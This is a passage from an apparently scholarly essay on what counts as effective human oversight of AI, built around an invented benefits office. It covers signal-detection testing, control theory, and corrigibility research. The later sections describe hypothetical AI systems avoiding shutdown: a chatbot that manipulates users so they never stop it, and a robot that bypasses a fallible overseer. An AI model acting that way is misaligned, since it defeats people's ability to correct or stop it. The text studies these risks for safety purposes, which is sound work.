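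- Explicit links connect what the AI does with human decisions. Looking forward, whoever makes a morally significant decision about the system should know that they are responsible for it. Looking back from an outcome, an investigator should be able to find the decisions that led to it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the last property is stricter than tracing, because the links must be open to inspection as well as exist. They regard the four properties as necessary but not sufficient. All four come in degrees, and they give no general threshold, leaving it to a close study of each setting. A developer can therefore use the list to improve a system, but could not use it alone to certify one.

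### Four conditions for the person in charge

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the individual overseer. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to do that. The answer is four conditions, the first three of which they also count as the conditions of moral responsibility:

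- Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives the overseer only a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course and follow through. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's attention wanders.
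- Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risks while giving other interests their due. A racist who overturned a university's high rankings of applicants of colour would have the other three conditions and fail this one.

The team summarizes this by equating effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This formula covers most of Article 14 of the AI Act, but fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the Act, which regulates what people do. The formula also reveals a gap in the article's list, which mentions interpreting a system's output but not understanding its input.

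The weak point of this account is the word "sufficient". Overseers have sufficient knowledge if they know enough to achieve their objectives, so whether the benefits officer has epistemic access depends on how many of the 20 errors an officer in that job ought to catch. Sterz and colleagues expressly leave open how much effectiveness is enough. An inspector who wanted to answer that question would have to count errors, as with the legal conditions.

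### What an inspector could test today

None of these papers provides a finished test. The checks in the table are suggestions, and most need only access to the system and its staff.

| Condition | A check that is possible now | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Alter one fact in a test case that ought to matter, then one that ought not to, and compare the outputs | Which facts ought to matter, and how often the system must get it right |
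| Tracing | Ask designers, managers and reviewers separately about the system's limits and about who answers for a wrong result | How much understanding is enough |
| Moral domain | Submit cases from outside the written domain and see whether the system declines them | Whether the boundary is in the right place |
| Compatible representations | Have reviewers predict the system's output on new cases; compare their definitions with those in the software | What degree of mismatch is acceptable |
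| Ability, authority and responsibility | Run a drill at the normal pace and see whether people can do what their job makes them answerable for | What success rate counts as ability |
| Links to human decisions | Pick past outcomes at random and try to find the decisions behind them | Whether those people were aware of their responsibility at the time |
| Causal power | Make a trial override and follow it to the final outcome | Little |
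| Epistemic access | Question the reviewer about the system; insert known errors | How many errors a reviewer may miss |
| Self-control | Examine shift lengths and workload; compare performance early and late in a shift | How much decline is tolerable |
| Fitting intentions | Look for targets, penalties and conflicting duties that discourage overrides | What the reviewer actually wants |

Causal power is by far the easiest to test. The paired cases for tracking are also practical, and they could catch a system that relies on the wrong property, as the wolf classifier did. But they catch only the faults that somebody thinks to test for. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree. Paired cases suit this because a series of them yields a rate of correct responses, which an inspector can compare across systems.

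Psychologists can measure whether people feel responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. This fits the theory that responsibility requires both knowledge and causal power. But these are perceptions, and people can feel responsible for things they couldn't have prevented, or feel innocent of things they could have prevented.

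Intentions are harder to test because the job itself can change them. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. This is modest evidence, because the workshops were short and the finding rests on participants' own impressions. But it suggests that considering every decision about a person, as the UK regulator expects of reviewers in its draft guidance, could reduce the motivation they need.

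### The benefits office

The reasons that matter most in the benefits office are the rules on who is entitled to the money. Among claimants whom the system recommends refusing, being entitled raises the chance of payment from about 4% (3 of 80) to 25% (5 of 20), so the office's decisions do track entitlement, but weakly. (They would probably track it better across all claims, including those the system recommends paying.)

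An inspector could test why the system recommends refusing a claim by submitting two claims that are identical except that one claimant's wages arrive on irregular dates. If the system recommends refusing only that claim, it is responding to a difference that is irrelevant in law. The officer may correct this in some files, but someone would have to change the software or exclude such claims from its domain to correct it in all of them.

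Tracing could fail in the same way as with the weapon. The supplier's engineers may know that the system handles irregular wages badly and assume the officer catches the mistakes. The officer may accept responsibility for the decisions while assuming the supplier has dealt with any serious faults. Each could pass an interview about their own job, so an inspector would have to compare their answers.

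The officer's authority also exceeds their ability, because they formally answer for long medical files as well as short ones but have only three minutes for each. Under Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule, the office should either give the officer more time or move some of the responsibility to the manager who set the pace. The lists in data-protection law could reveal the same shortage of time, but they give less guidance on who should answer for it.

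Under the conditions set by Sterz and colleagues, the officer has causal power, and presumably self-control, since review takes five hours a week. Epistemic access is doubtful for the longer files. The officer's intentions depend on facts the example leaves out. For instance, a well-meaning officer might start letting doubtful refusals through if every override required a written report and refusals did not.

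This view differs most from data-protection law if the office removes the officer. The office could still meet both tracking and tracing if the system applied the entitlement rules reliably and a manager understood the system's limits and answered for the results. The UK Act would still treat every significant decision as solely automated and give claimants the extra safeguards. The manager might satisfy a claimant who wants the right decision and somebody to complain to, but would not satisfy one who wants a person to have read the file.

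### Which reasons?

Critics object that the definition does not resolve the dispute, because people who disagreed about what makes control "meaningful" will now disagree about which reasons, and whose, are "relevant". *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) examines three proposals for narrowing the choice of reasons.

Herman Veluwenkamp, a philosopher who also worked on the four engineering properties, would count only good reasons, not every motive people have. But a self-driving car built this way might refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino, and many people would think the car shouldn't make that decision. A moral domain could address this by excluding the choice of destination from what the car considers. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio instead rank reasons by how closely they bear on the system's immediate behaviour. In their example, a driver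 wants to steer, and the car lets her until she fails to slow for an obstacle. It then takes over because her momentary wish conflicts with the more general aim of safety.

Kozlovski finds all three incomplete, because even a full list of relevant reasons may not settle what to do. For example, two patients may need the same organ, with good reasons for choosing either and no common unit for weighing those reasons. A system could give each reason a number and compute an answer, but this would falsely imply that one choice was better.

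Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who defend the framework, concede that people who accept tracking can still disagree about whether a system achieves it, because they hold different norms. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio likewise call the choice of reasons a matter on which "reasonable persons and policy-makers may disagree". They reply that a definition of control doesn't have to settle that choice. Designers must first identify the relevant people and reasons in each setting, and in traffic, for example, public authorities have already laid down most of them. Kozlovski himself wants to repair the framework rather than abandon it. One remedy he considers is a system that detects undecided cases and passes them to a person.

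This reply is reasonable for a design method but less satisfactory for a legal test, because two inspectors with different lists of reasons could reach opposite verdicts on the same system. In the benefits office, the problem is small when the question is whether a claimant's income falls below a fixed limit, because legislation has supplied the reason. It is larger when the law lets the office excuse a missed appointment for "good cause". A minister who wants to deter missed appointments and a claimant who stayed at home with a sick child may weigh that excuse differently, and somebody with the authority to decide must choose between their views before an inspector can test whether the system tracks the right reasons.

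## Definition by measured performance

Applying either the legal or the philosophical definition eventually requires counting errors. On the performance view, oversight is effective to the degree that it makes harms rarer or less severe than they would be if the same system ran without it. Training, authority and good intentions matter only if they help produce that result.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, also judges oversight by its results. It defines effective oversight as human involvement that has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" by preventing or mitigating harm, promoting fairness and improving the quality and accountability of decisions.

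### The Dagstuhl framework

In summer 2025, computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars, to discuss what makes oversight effective. According to the seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, one working group concluded that oversight is effective only when the risks are sufficiently reduced. Another group proposed comparing how an AI system performs with and without oversight.

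*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. The effectiveness of oversight depends on the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms" from the system's operations. An office can therefore have human oversight that doesn't reduce harm, because the reduction determines how effective the oversight is, not whether it exists.

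Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways to reduce harm. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as the officer might when a medical file is too long for the benefits system. In error detection, a person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them, as the officer does now. Synergy requires the person and the system together to do better than either would alone, so the person must also leave good outputs untouched. The benefits office can't tell whether it achieves synergy, because nobody knows how many wrong decisions the officer would make without the system.

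The framework also covers people who never see an individual file. It distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers look for patterns and fix the system, and from compliance oversight, in which somebody enforces legal and contractual duties. Suppose half of the benefits system's 20 weekly errors come from how it reads irregular wages. The officer catches five errors a week. An engineer who spotted the problem in a month's figures and corrected it would remove ten, so an inspector who tested only the officer would miss the more useful safeguard.

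The framework also helps explain a poor result. An overseer needs to have the relevant information, notice it, interpret it correctly, and have a workable way to intervene. If the officer misses an error because the payslip isn't on the screen, the office needs better software. More time might help an officer who overlooks a payslip that is on the screen, and training might help one who misreads it.

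Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting all this, which they tried on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that responsibility would be diffused between two designated overseers. These trials suggest that the template is useful for design, but they didn't measure whether oversight reduced any harm. How to evaluate effectiveness is one of the framework's open problems.

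### From checklist to experiment

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), an earlier version of the compliance-testing paper mentioned at the start, describes a range of possible tests. At one end, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been warned about trusting AI too much, that the overseer has had adequate training, and that there is a stop button.

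Checklists are cheap and resemble the audits that companies already use for other software. But an auditor could always add another requirement to a checklist for oversight, such as a further skill or a maximum shift length, and could specify each one in more detail. Nor is it clear how often an auditor should repeat the check. More seriously, an office could tick every item and still let every error through.

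At the other end, researchers run an experiment in which real overseers monitor a system for a set period, and record whether the overseers detect problematic outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right outputs. They could also compare designs, such as different ways of explaining an output. The experiment provides direct evidence of effectiveness, but it requires expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not carry over to another office. It may also need repeating after a software update or a change of staff. One experiment often won't settle which design is best, so regulators may need meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

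Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists and experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. This would save money, but the benefits office would probably pass the checklist clearly, so no experiment would be run there. A regulator could also test a random selection of the offices that pass.

The current lack of concrete standards also causes problems. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that an organisation could defend whatever it had done as the best possible option. Honest small businesses, meanwhile, can't tell whether they comply.

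### Signal detection

An experiment needs a way to score reviewers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, including both inaccurate and unfair outputs. They propose analysing this with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements based on noisy evidence. In the benefits office, the signal is a wrong recommendation, and the officer responds by overruling it. The 100 files then fall into four groups, depending on whether the recommendation was wrong and whether the officer overruled it.

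| | Officer overrules | Officer lets it stand |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is wrong (20 files) | Hit: 5 | Miss: 15 |
| Recommendation is right (80 files) | False alarm: 3 | Correct acceptance: 77 |

The theory assumes that the officer feels some degree of suspicion about each file. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the levels overlap because some errors look plausible and some correct refusals look odd. The officer overrules the recommendation when suspicion passes a threshold.

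Two numbers describe the officer. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong recommendations and for right ones, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is how far the officer's threshold lies from the midpoint between those averages. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas, where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate:

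d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.16) is about −1, because about 16% of a bell curve lies more than one standard deviation below its average. For the officer:

- H = 5/20 = 0.25, so z(H) ≈ −0.67
- F = 3/80 = 0.0375, so z(F) ≈ −1.78
- d′ ≈ −0.67 + 1.78 = 1.11
- c ≈ −½ (−0.67 − 1.78) ≈ 1.23

A d′ of 0 would mean that the officer couldn't tell right recommendations from wrong ones. At 1.11, an officer with a neutral threshold would judge about 71% of each correctly. This officer's threshold is far from neutral. The positive c means that the officer needs strong evidence before overruling the system, so both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are low.

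Problems with d′ and c often need different remedies. More time or better information should raise d′, while instructions and incentives mostly move the threshold, c. The threshold can shift without a clear change in accuracy. In a word-puzzle experiment with 290 people, Benk and Miller found that giving people an AI's recommendation shifted their threshold, with no significant difference in overall accuracy.

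Hit rates alone can also mislead, because they don't count the correct recommendations that an overseer wrongly rejects. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as overseers of another AI's recommendations. Together, the overseers caught at least 99% of the planted errors, whether or not the recommendation came with an account of how the AI had checked its work. But as that account became more detailed, one overseer with a nearly perfect hit rate went from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to wrongly rejecting 96%.

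### What counts as worse

If every wrong decision counts equally, the officer's five hours of work reduce the weekly total by 10%, from 20 to 18. Many people would consider a wrong refusal worse than a wrong grant, because it can leave someone unable to pay the rent. If a wrong refusal counts w times as much as a wrong grant, the harm is 20w without the officer and 15w + 3 with the officer, so the officer reduces harm whenever w is more than 0.6.

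At w = 5, harm falls by 22%, from 100 to 78. The reduction stays below 25% however large w is, because the officer catches only a quarter of the errors. A minister who worried mainly about overpayments might set w at 0.5, and the officer would then raise harm slightly, from 10 to 10.5.

The weight also affects how willing the officer should be to overrule. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that the best threshold depends on the value of each kind of right and wrong decision. The officer should overrule when the evidence in the file is at least β times as likely to accompany a wrong recommendation as a right one. Here β = (80/20) × (1/w) = 4/w, and the corresponding value of c is ln(β)/d′.

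With equal weights, the best c is about 1.25, almost exactly the officer's current threshold. An officer who lets three-quarters of the errors through may therefore be making the best use of limited ability, without being lazy or blindly trusting the machine. A sensible reviewer takes into account that the system is right four times in five. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) similarly finds that a person using such a system does best by changing their threshold depending on its output.

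At w = 5, the best c falls to about −0.2, so the officer should overrule nearly half of the files. The table compares this with other arrangements, using the theory's expected values for hypothetical ones.

| Arrangement | Files overruled | Wrong refusals left | Wrong grants | Total wrong | Harm at w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No officer | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| An officer who overrules 8 files at random | 8 | 18.4 | 6.4 | 24.8 | 98.4 |
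| The officer in the example | 8 | 15 | 3 | 18 | 78 |
| An officer who overrules 8 files, all of them wrong | 8 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 60 |
| The officer in the example with c = −0.2 | 44.5 | 4.5 | 29 | 33.5 | 51.5 |
| The office pays every claim | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

An override rate of 8% can go with anything from 12 wrong decisions to nearly 25. A rate of 44.5% might look like chaos, but it produces the least harm in the table if a wrong refusal counts five times as much. (At that weight, the current review is also barely better than paying everyone, which might make the office reconsider either the weight or the review.)

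Agreement rates, the complement of override rates, have misled people in medicine too. Campagner (2026) examined four case studies, including some on X-rays and MRI scans, in which clinicians and AI systems agreed up to 81% of the time. The AI's influence on decision quality still varied considerably across the four studies.

### A usable test

The most practical way to measure hits and false alarms is to seed the queue with known errors. Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar plan a software toolkit to make oversight testable, but an inspector could test the benefits office with ordinary tools.

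Specialists would first establish the right decision for a set of old, anonymised files. The inspector would then prepare two versions of each file, one with the right recommendation and one with a wrong one, and show each officer only one version of a given file. Chen and colleagues used such pairs and also recorded whether an overseer who rejected a wrong recommendation had named the actual fault. This check is worth copying because an officer can reject a wrong recommendation for a bad reason.

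The test files would go into the normal queue at the normal pace, with any resulting letters or payments blocked. The officers would know that the office runs such tests, but not which files are tests. About one file in five should contain an error, as in real work. Many more errors would probably make officers more suspicious than usual, which would shift the threshold the test was meant to measure.

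A comparison group of officers, chosen at random, would decide the same files without seeing the recommendations. The system's score is already known, because the inspector wrote the recommendations. The three sets of results would show whether officers with the system do better than the system alone and better than officers alone. If officers without recommendations caught more errors, the recommendations would be making officers' judgement worse.

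A single week is too short, since the officer's true d′ could still be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.9. A test with 100 seeded errors would measure the hit rate to within about 10 percentage points. Keeping the normal proportion of errors would require another 400 correct recommendations, and the test would take 25 hours at three minutes a file. If specialists needed half an hour to establish each right answer, preparation would take another 250 hours. Detecting an improvement in the hit rate from 25% to 40% would require about 150 seeded errors in each group, spread over several officers so that one unusually good officer doesn't distort the result.

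Seeding helps most with rare failures. Suppose that the system confuses two claimants with the same name once in every 1,000 files. In an office that handles 100 files a week, an inspector would wait more than 11 years for 59 such cases, but could test 59 seeded cases in weeks. If the officers caught all 59, the inspector could be 95% confident that they miss no more than 5% of such errors. Allowing one miss raises the number of cases required to 93, and showing that officers miss no more than 1% takes 299 cases without a miss. Seeding works only for failures that somebody has thought of, so the inspector should add new kinds as complaints and appeals reveal them.

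The inspector also needs to set a pass mark before the test. It might require officers to catch at least half of the wrong recommendations while overruling no more than 5% of the right ones, which takes a d′ of about 1.64. The officer in the example can't reach this by changing their threshold for overruling the system, because if they overruled 5% of the right recommendations, they would catch only about 30% of the wrong ones. The office would have to provide more time, better information or better training.

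The pass mark should also allow for chance. Officers who catch exactly half of all errors in the long run would catch fewer than 50 out of 100 in about 46% of tests. A regulator who wants to avoid failing such officers must accept that some worse ones will pass.

### Missing answers, individual rights and the pass mark

All these calculations require correct answers to compare against, which high-risk work often lacks, especially on contested questions such as fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, imagine a provider of recruitment software that defines unfairness by its own minimum selection rates for minority groups. It is unclear whether an employer's overseer would have to accept that definition, and the standard may change. Laux and Ruschemeier think that, for now, only expert testimony can prove that automation bias has occurred.

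Seeding errors avoids part of the problem, because whoever plants an error knows where it is. This can work for unfair outputs too, but Langer, Baum and Schlicker stress that somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (Jakob, 2026) takes a first step towards applying signal detection to real judgements of discrimination. It separates people's ability to recognise discrimination from their tendency to report it.

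When cases call for judgement, two specialists could decide each file independently. If they agreed on only 85% of files, an inspector could hardly expect officers to agree with either specialist more often than that. The benefits office could also limit the test to questions with clear answers, such as whether an income is below the legal limit. But this would leave out questions such as whether a claimant had "good cause" for missing an appointment, and such judgements are one of the main reasons to have a person in the office.

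Even a sound test measures average performance, while rights belong to individuals. A better average does not help the 15 people who still lose their money each week. It can also hide differences between groups. The five errors that the officer catches might all affect people with regular salaries, while the 15 that get through might all affect people with irregular wages. An inspector can address this second problem by reporting results for each group and setting a minimum for each. This is expensive because every group needs a full sample, so five groups would need 500 seeded errors instead of 100.

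Separate results still don't cover everything that people want from a human reviewer. According to a summary by the research programme AlgoSoc, Crootof, Kaminski and Price list eight roles for a human in the loop, and improving accuracy is only one. Some claimants want a person to read the file whatever the result. Defenders of performance tests can reply that the law can both keep a right to human review and test performance. Such a right gives little protection if the reviewer would miss the error anyway, and an individual claimant can't find out how likely that is. This seems a good argument for adding a performance test to the legal conditions, but not for replacing them with one.

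The pass mark and the weight w are also value judgements, and experiments cannot determine them. The legal working group at Dagstuhl concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires normative judgement, as Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report. The usual reply is that other definitions require the same choice in a less visible form. A regulator who decides that three minutes a file is enough has implicitly accepted some number of missed errors. If the regulator instead publishes a weight of 5 and a pass mark of 50%, claimants can argue that they are too low.

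That is an advantage, but it doesn't settle who should choose the pass mark. The office and its supplier both have an interest in a low one, so a legislature or regulator would be a better choice. It would need to set a different mark for each use. Catching half of the wrong refusals would double the benefits officer's hit rate, but a hospital would be alarmed by a radiologist who caught only half of the brain haemorrhages an AI system had missed.

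## Definition by formal properties of the machine and its controller

A count of caught errors measures how well reviewers did on the test files, but not whether anyone could have stopped or redirected the system if something else had gone wrong. Control engineers and some AI researchers therefore define control by what would happen if a person intervened. They treat control as a property of the human and the machine together, and one they can describe exactly with mathematics.

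### Controllability and feedback

Around 1960, Rudolf Kalman gave a precise definition of controllability in control theory, the engineering mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots. A system's state is the set of numbers that describes it at a given moment, and people can change that state through inputs. The system is controllable if, from any starting state, some sequence of inputs will take it to any other state in a finite time.

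Suppose one heater warms two rooms equally, and both start at 15 °C. The occupants can bring both rooms to 20 °C, but no setting gives 18 °C in one and 22 °C in the other, so the pair of rooms is not controllable. A linear system with current state x, input u and next state Ax + Bu passes Kalman's test for controllability if the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, the number of state variables. If the rooms lose no heat, both columns of this matrix are (1, 1), so its rank is 1, not 2. A separate heater in each room would raise the rank to 2 and make the pair controllable.

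This test gives a clear yes or no, unlike most of the legal and philosophical conditions. But it needs equations for the system, and nobody has usable ones for a large AI model or a benefits office. It also requires only that a suitable input exists, and an operator who doesn't know the system's state may be unable to find that input. Engineers therefore also ask whether a system is observable, meaning that its outputs are enough to work out its state.

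Most practical control relies on feedback. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* divides a feedback loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, which repeat until the system reaches its goal. In the invented benefits office, the loop is open if nobody learns which refusals claimants overturn on appeal, and closed if the appeal results reach somebody who can change the software.

"Human supervisory control" doesn't require a person to act each time the control loop runs. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition of the term, in which people intermittently program a computer and continually receive information from it, while the computer runs the loop itself.

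### Requisite variety

A working control loop can still have too few responses for the disturbances it faces. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby expressed this in 1956 as the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of different disturbances or responses. If each disturbance leads to a different outcome under any fixed response, a controller with R responses to D disturbances can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R.

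For example, the weather might lower a room's temperature from 20 °C by 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 degrees. If the heater can only be off or add 6 degrees, it can at best limit the room to three temperatures: 16, 18 and 20 °C. This matches the law, since six possible drops divided by two heater settings is three. A heater that can add 0, 4 or 8 degrees can limit the room to two temperatures, 18 and 20 °C. Only a heater with six settings can hold the room at exactly 20 °C whatever the weather.

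But if the occupants are comfortable anywhere between 16 and 20 °C, two settings are enough. So whether a controller has enough variety depends on which outcomes people will accept, and Ashby's law can't determine that.

A reviewer who can only press a stop button also has two responses. This may be enough for an industrial robot that is harmless when it stands still, but not for a benefits system that misreads wages, confuses claimants with the same name and loses medical evidence. Each of these faults needs a different repair, and claimants still need their money while the system is off.

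*Reframing AI Loss of Control* also distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do in practice, and applies Ashby's law to the second. A powerful heater will still fail to keep a house warm in a blizzard if its owner has set it never to run at full power. Similarly, an officer who has the power to override a system will still fail to control it if a manager punishes overrides.

### The ISO/IEC specification

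ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), an international technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, applies several of these ideas to AI. It covers whether people can observe and change a system's state, the process and cost of transferring control between parties, how to react to uncertainty during the transfer, and how to verify and validate all of this. The final draft also covers the side effects of changing a system's state and the difference between open and closed loops.

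An inspector could apply these headings to the benefits office by checking whether staff can tell if the system is running, paused or faulty, then ordering a switch to manual work and seeing what happens to half-finished files. The inspector may learn the most from the extra work this creates. If deciding a claim from scratch takes half an hour, the 100 claims that the system now recommends refusing each week would take 50 hours, which is more than one officer can work, so the office could turn the system off but couldn't manage without it for long.

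The specification provides principles and approaches, so anyone using it to judge a particular system still has to decide how long a handover may take and how much it may cost.

### Machines that accept correction

Unlike a heater, an AI system with a long-term objective might act to prevent people from turning it off, because it is usually more likely to achieve the objective if it keeps running. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) imagine a highly competent chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot could steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new window when the user does.

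Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 that designers should aim for "corrigible" systems, which accept correction from outside. Carey and Everitt quote their four minimum requirements:

- The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least to tell the programmers.
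- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself or creates new systems.

These requirements state a goal but not how to achieve it. The second also concerns what a system is trying to do, which is harder to establish than what it does.

An early proposal, utility indifference, was to make up for the points a machine loses by being shut down. If the machine's expected score is 10 for carrying on and 0 for stopping, its designers add 10 points when it receives a stop instruction. Preventing the instruction then does not raise its score. But neither does keeping the stop button working, or making sure that the user has the information needed to decide whether to press it. The machine may also pass its work to other programs that ignore the button.

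A later version, causal indifference, makes the machine plan both for receiving a stop instruction and for not receiving one, while ignoring its own influence on which occurs. This gives the machine a reason to keep the button working and to avoid creating programs that ignore it, but still no reason to keep the user properly informed.

### The off-switch game

Another approach is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot tries to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly how much the human values its plan. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

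Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Switching off is worth 0. If the human knows the plan's actual value and chooses correctly, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Robot acts at once | Robot waits for the human | Robot switches itself off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan is good (60%) | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Plan is bad (40%) | −10 | 0 | 0 |
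| Expected value | +2 | +6 | 0 |

The robot does best by waiting, because the human blocks bad plans and allows good ones. It gains nothing from waiting if it is certain the plan is good, so its willingness to accept correction depends on its uncertainty.

The robot's incentive to wait also depends on the human's judgement. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, the expected value of waiting falls to 6 − 10e. Waiting is then better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4, the robot's estimate of the chance that its plan is bad. A robot that is 95% sure of its plan would bypass a human who errs 10% of the time, since acting is worth 9 and waiting 8.5. If that 95% is badly mistaken, the robot would bypass the human in the kind of case the off switch was meant for.

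The officer in the benefits office would barely pass this test. Suppose the system scores +1 for each correct refusal sent out, −1 for each wrong one and 0 for each one the officer withdraws. Its expected weekly score would be 80 − 20 = 60 if it acted alone, and 77 − 15 = 62 if it waited for the officer, who withdraws three correct refusals and five wrong ones. If the officer withdrew six correct refusals a week instead of three, waiting would score only 59, and the system would score higher by ignoring the officer.

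*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot may have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. This makes the robot's behaviour easier to predict. But the robot still obeys only when it calculates that obeying is better, so people don't have the final say.

### Shutdown instructability

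Carey and Everitt set out to define a machine that people can shut down even if its calculations are wrong. They model a sequence in which the machine acts, the human does or doesn't request a shutdown, the machine responds, and it then either shuts down or keeps running. A machine is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if somebody requests a shutdown, the machine and any systems it has created shut down. Formally, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is the request, S = 0 is shutdown, and "do" means that a tester imposes the request instead of waiting for one.
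- Vigilance: the machine's conduct leaves the human able and disposed to request a shutdown whenever, on the information available to the human, continuing has a lower expected value than stopping.
- Caution: shutting the machine down leaves the human, on average, no worse off than some neutral level. Formally, E[U] ≥ 0 if the machine shuts down, where U is the value of the outcome to the human.

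Caution is needed because a machine can obey a vigilant owner and still leave the owner worse off than without the machine. Suppose a machine has made itself indispensable, so that continuing is worth −20 to its owner and stopping is worth −50. A vigilant owner would keep it running, and the machine would never disobey.

Together, the three conditions guarantee that the human does no worse on average than the neutral level of zero. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks for a shutdown and the obedient machine shuts down. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, which has a value of at least zero under the caution condition.

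Carey and Everitt compare this with "shutdown alignment", where a machine shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. Shutdown alignment needs less supervision, but it allows strange behaviour. For example, a chatbot could work out what the user needs, manipulate the user into requesting the opposite, and then do the opposite of the request. The chatbot would shut down exactly when it should, but a user who came to care mainly about being obeyed would be worse off than with no chatbot.

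A further property, "non-obstruction", rules this out. It requires that the user do at least as well with the machine as by shutting it down, even if the user's values and behaviour change in certain ways. Carey and Everitt prove that being obedient and ensuring vigilance are together necessary and sufficient for a machine to have this property for every change that leaves the user vigilant.

| Property | What it guarantees | What it assumes about the human |
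|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | The programmers keep the ability to correct the machine | They notice what needs correcting |
| Utility indifference | The machine gains nothing by causing or preventing a stop instruction | They stay well informed and keep the switch working without the machine's help |
| Deferring in the off-switch game | The machine waits when it expects human judgement to improve the result | Their judgement is good enough, by the machine's estimate |
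| Shutdown instructability | The human does no worse on average than a neutral level | They always ask for a shutdown when they should |
| Shutdown alignment, with caution | The same | Little, but the machine must know what they value |
| Non-obstruction | The machine is at least as good for them as shutting it down, even if their values change | Their values and behaviour change only in the ways considered |

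An inspector could test obedience directly by giving stop commands at unexpected moments, including some when no real user would want to stop. Carey and Everitt consider their definition easier to test than corrigibility because it concerns behaviour and doesn't require access to the machine's internals. But their guarantee requires the machine to obey every time, and no number of trials can prove that. As with seeded errors, even after 299 successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

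Vigilance is even more demanding, because it also has to hold every time and few people are that reliable. But it depends on the information available, so an officer could count as vigilant while missing an error that nothing on the screen suggests. A user who constantly asks the machine to shut down, and never lets it do anything, also counts as vigilant.

Vigilance and caution both depend on what is really good for the human. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises task performance subject to their three conditions, but they acknowledge that using it directly would require the human's true values. Designers who could specify those values could build a machine to pursue them, and would have much less need for a way to stop it.

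Even "shutdown" needs a definition. Cutting the power works for a simple machine, but it could be dangerous if the machine runs an electricity network, and useless if the machine has already handed its work to other systems. Carey and Everitt suggest that a machine should ideally stop influencing the world and return control responsibly to the user. In the benefits office, this might mean finishing or cancelling queued letters and giving staff a list of undecided claims.

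### Control as setting and achieving goals

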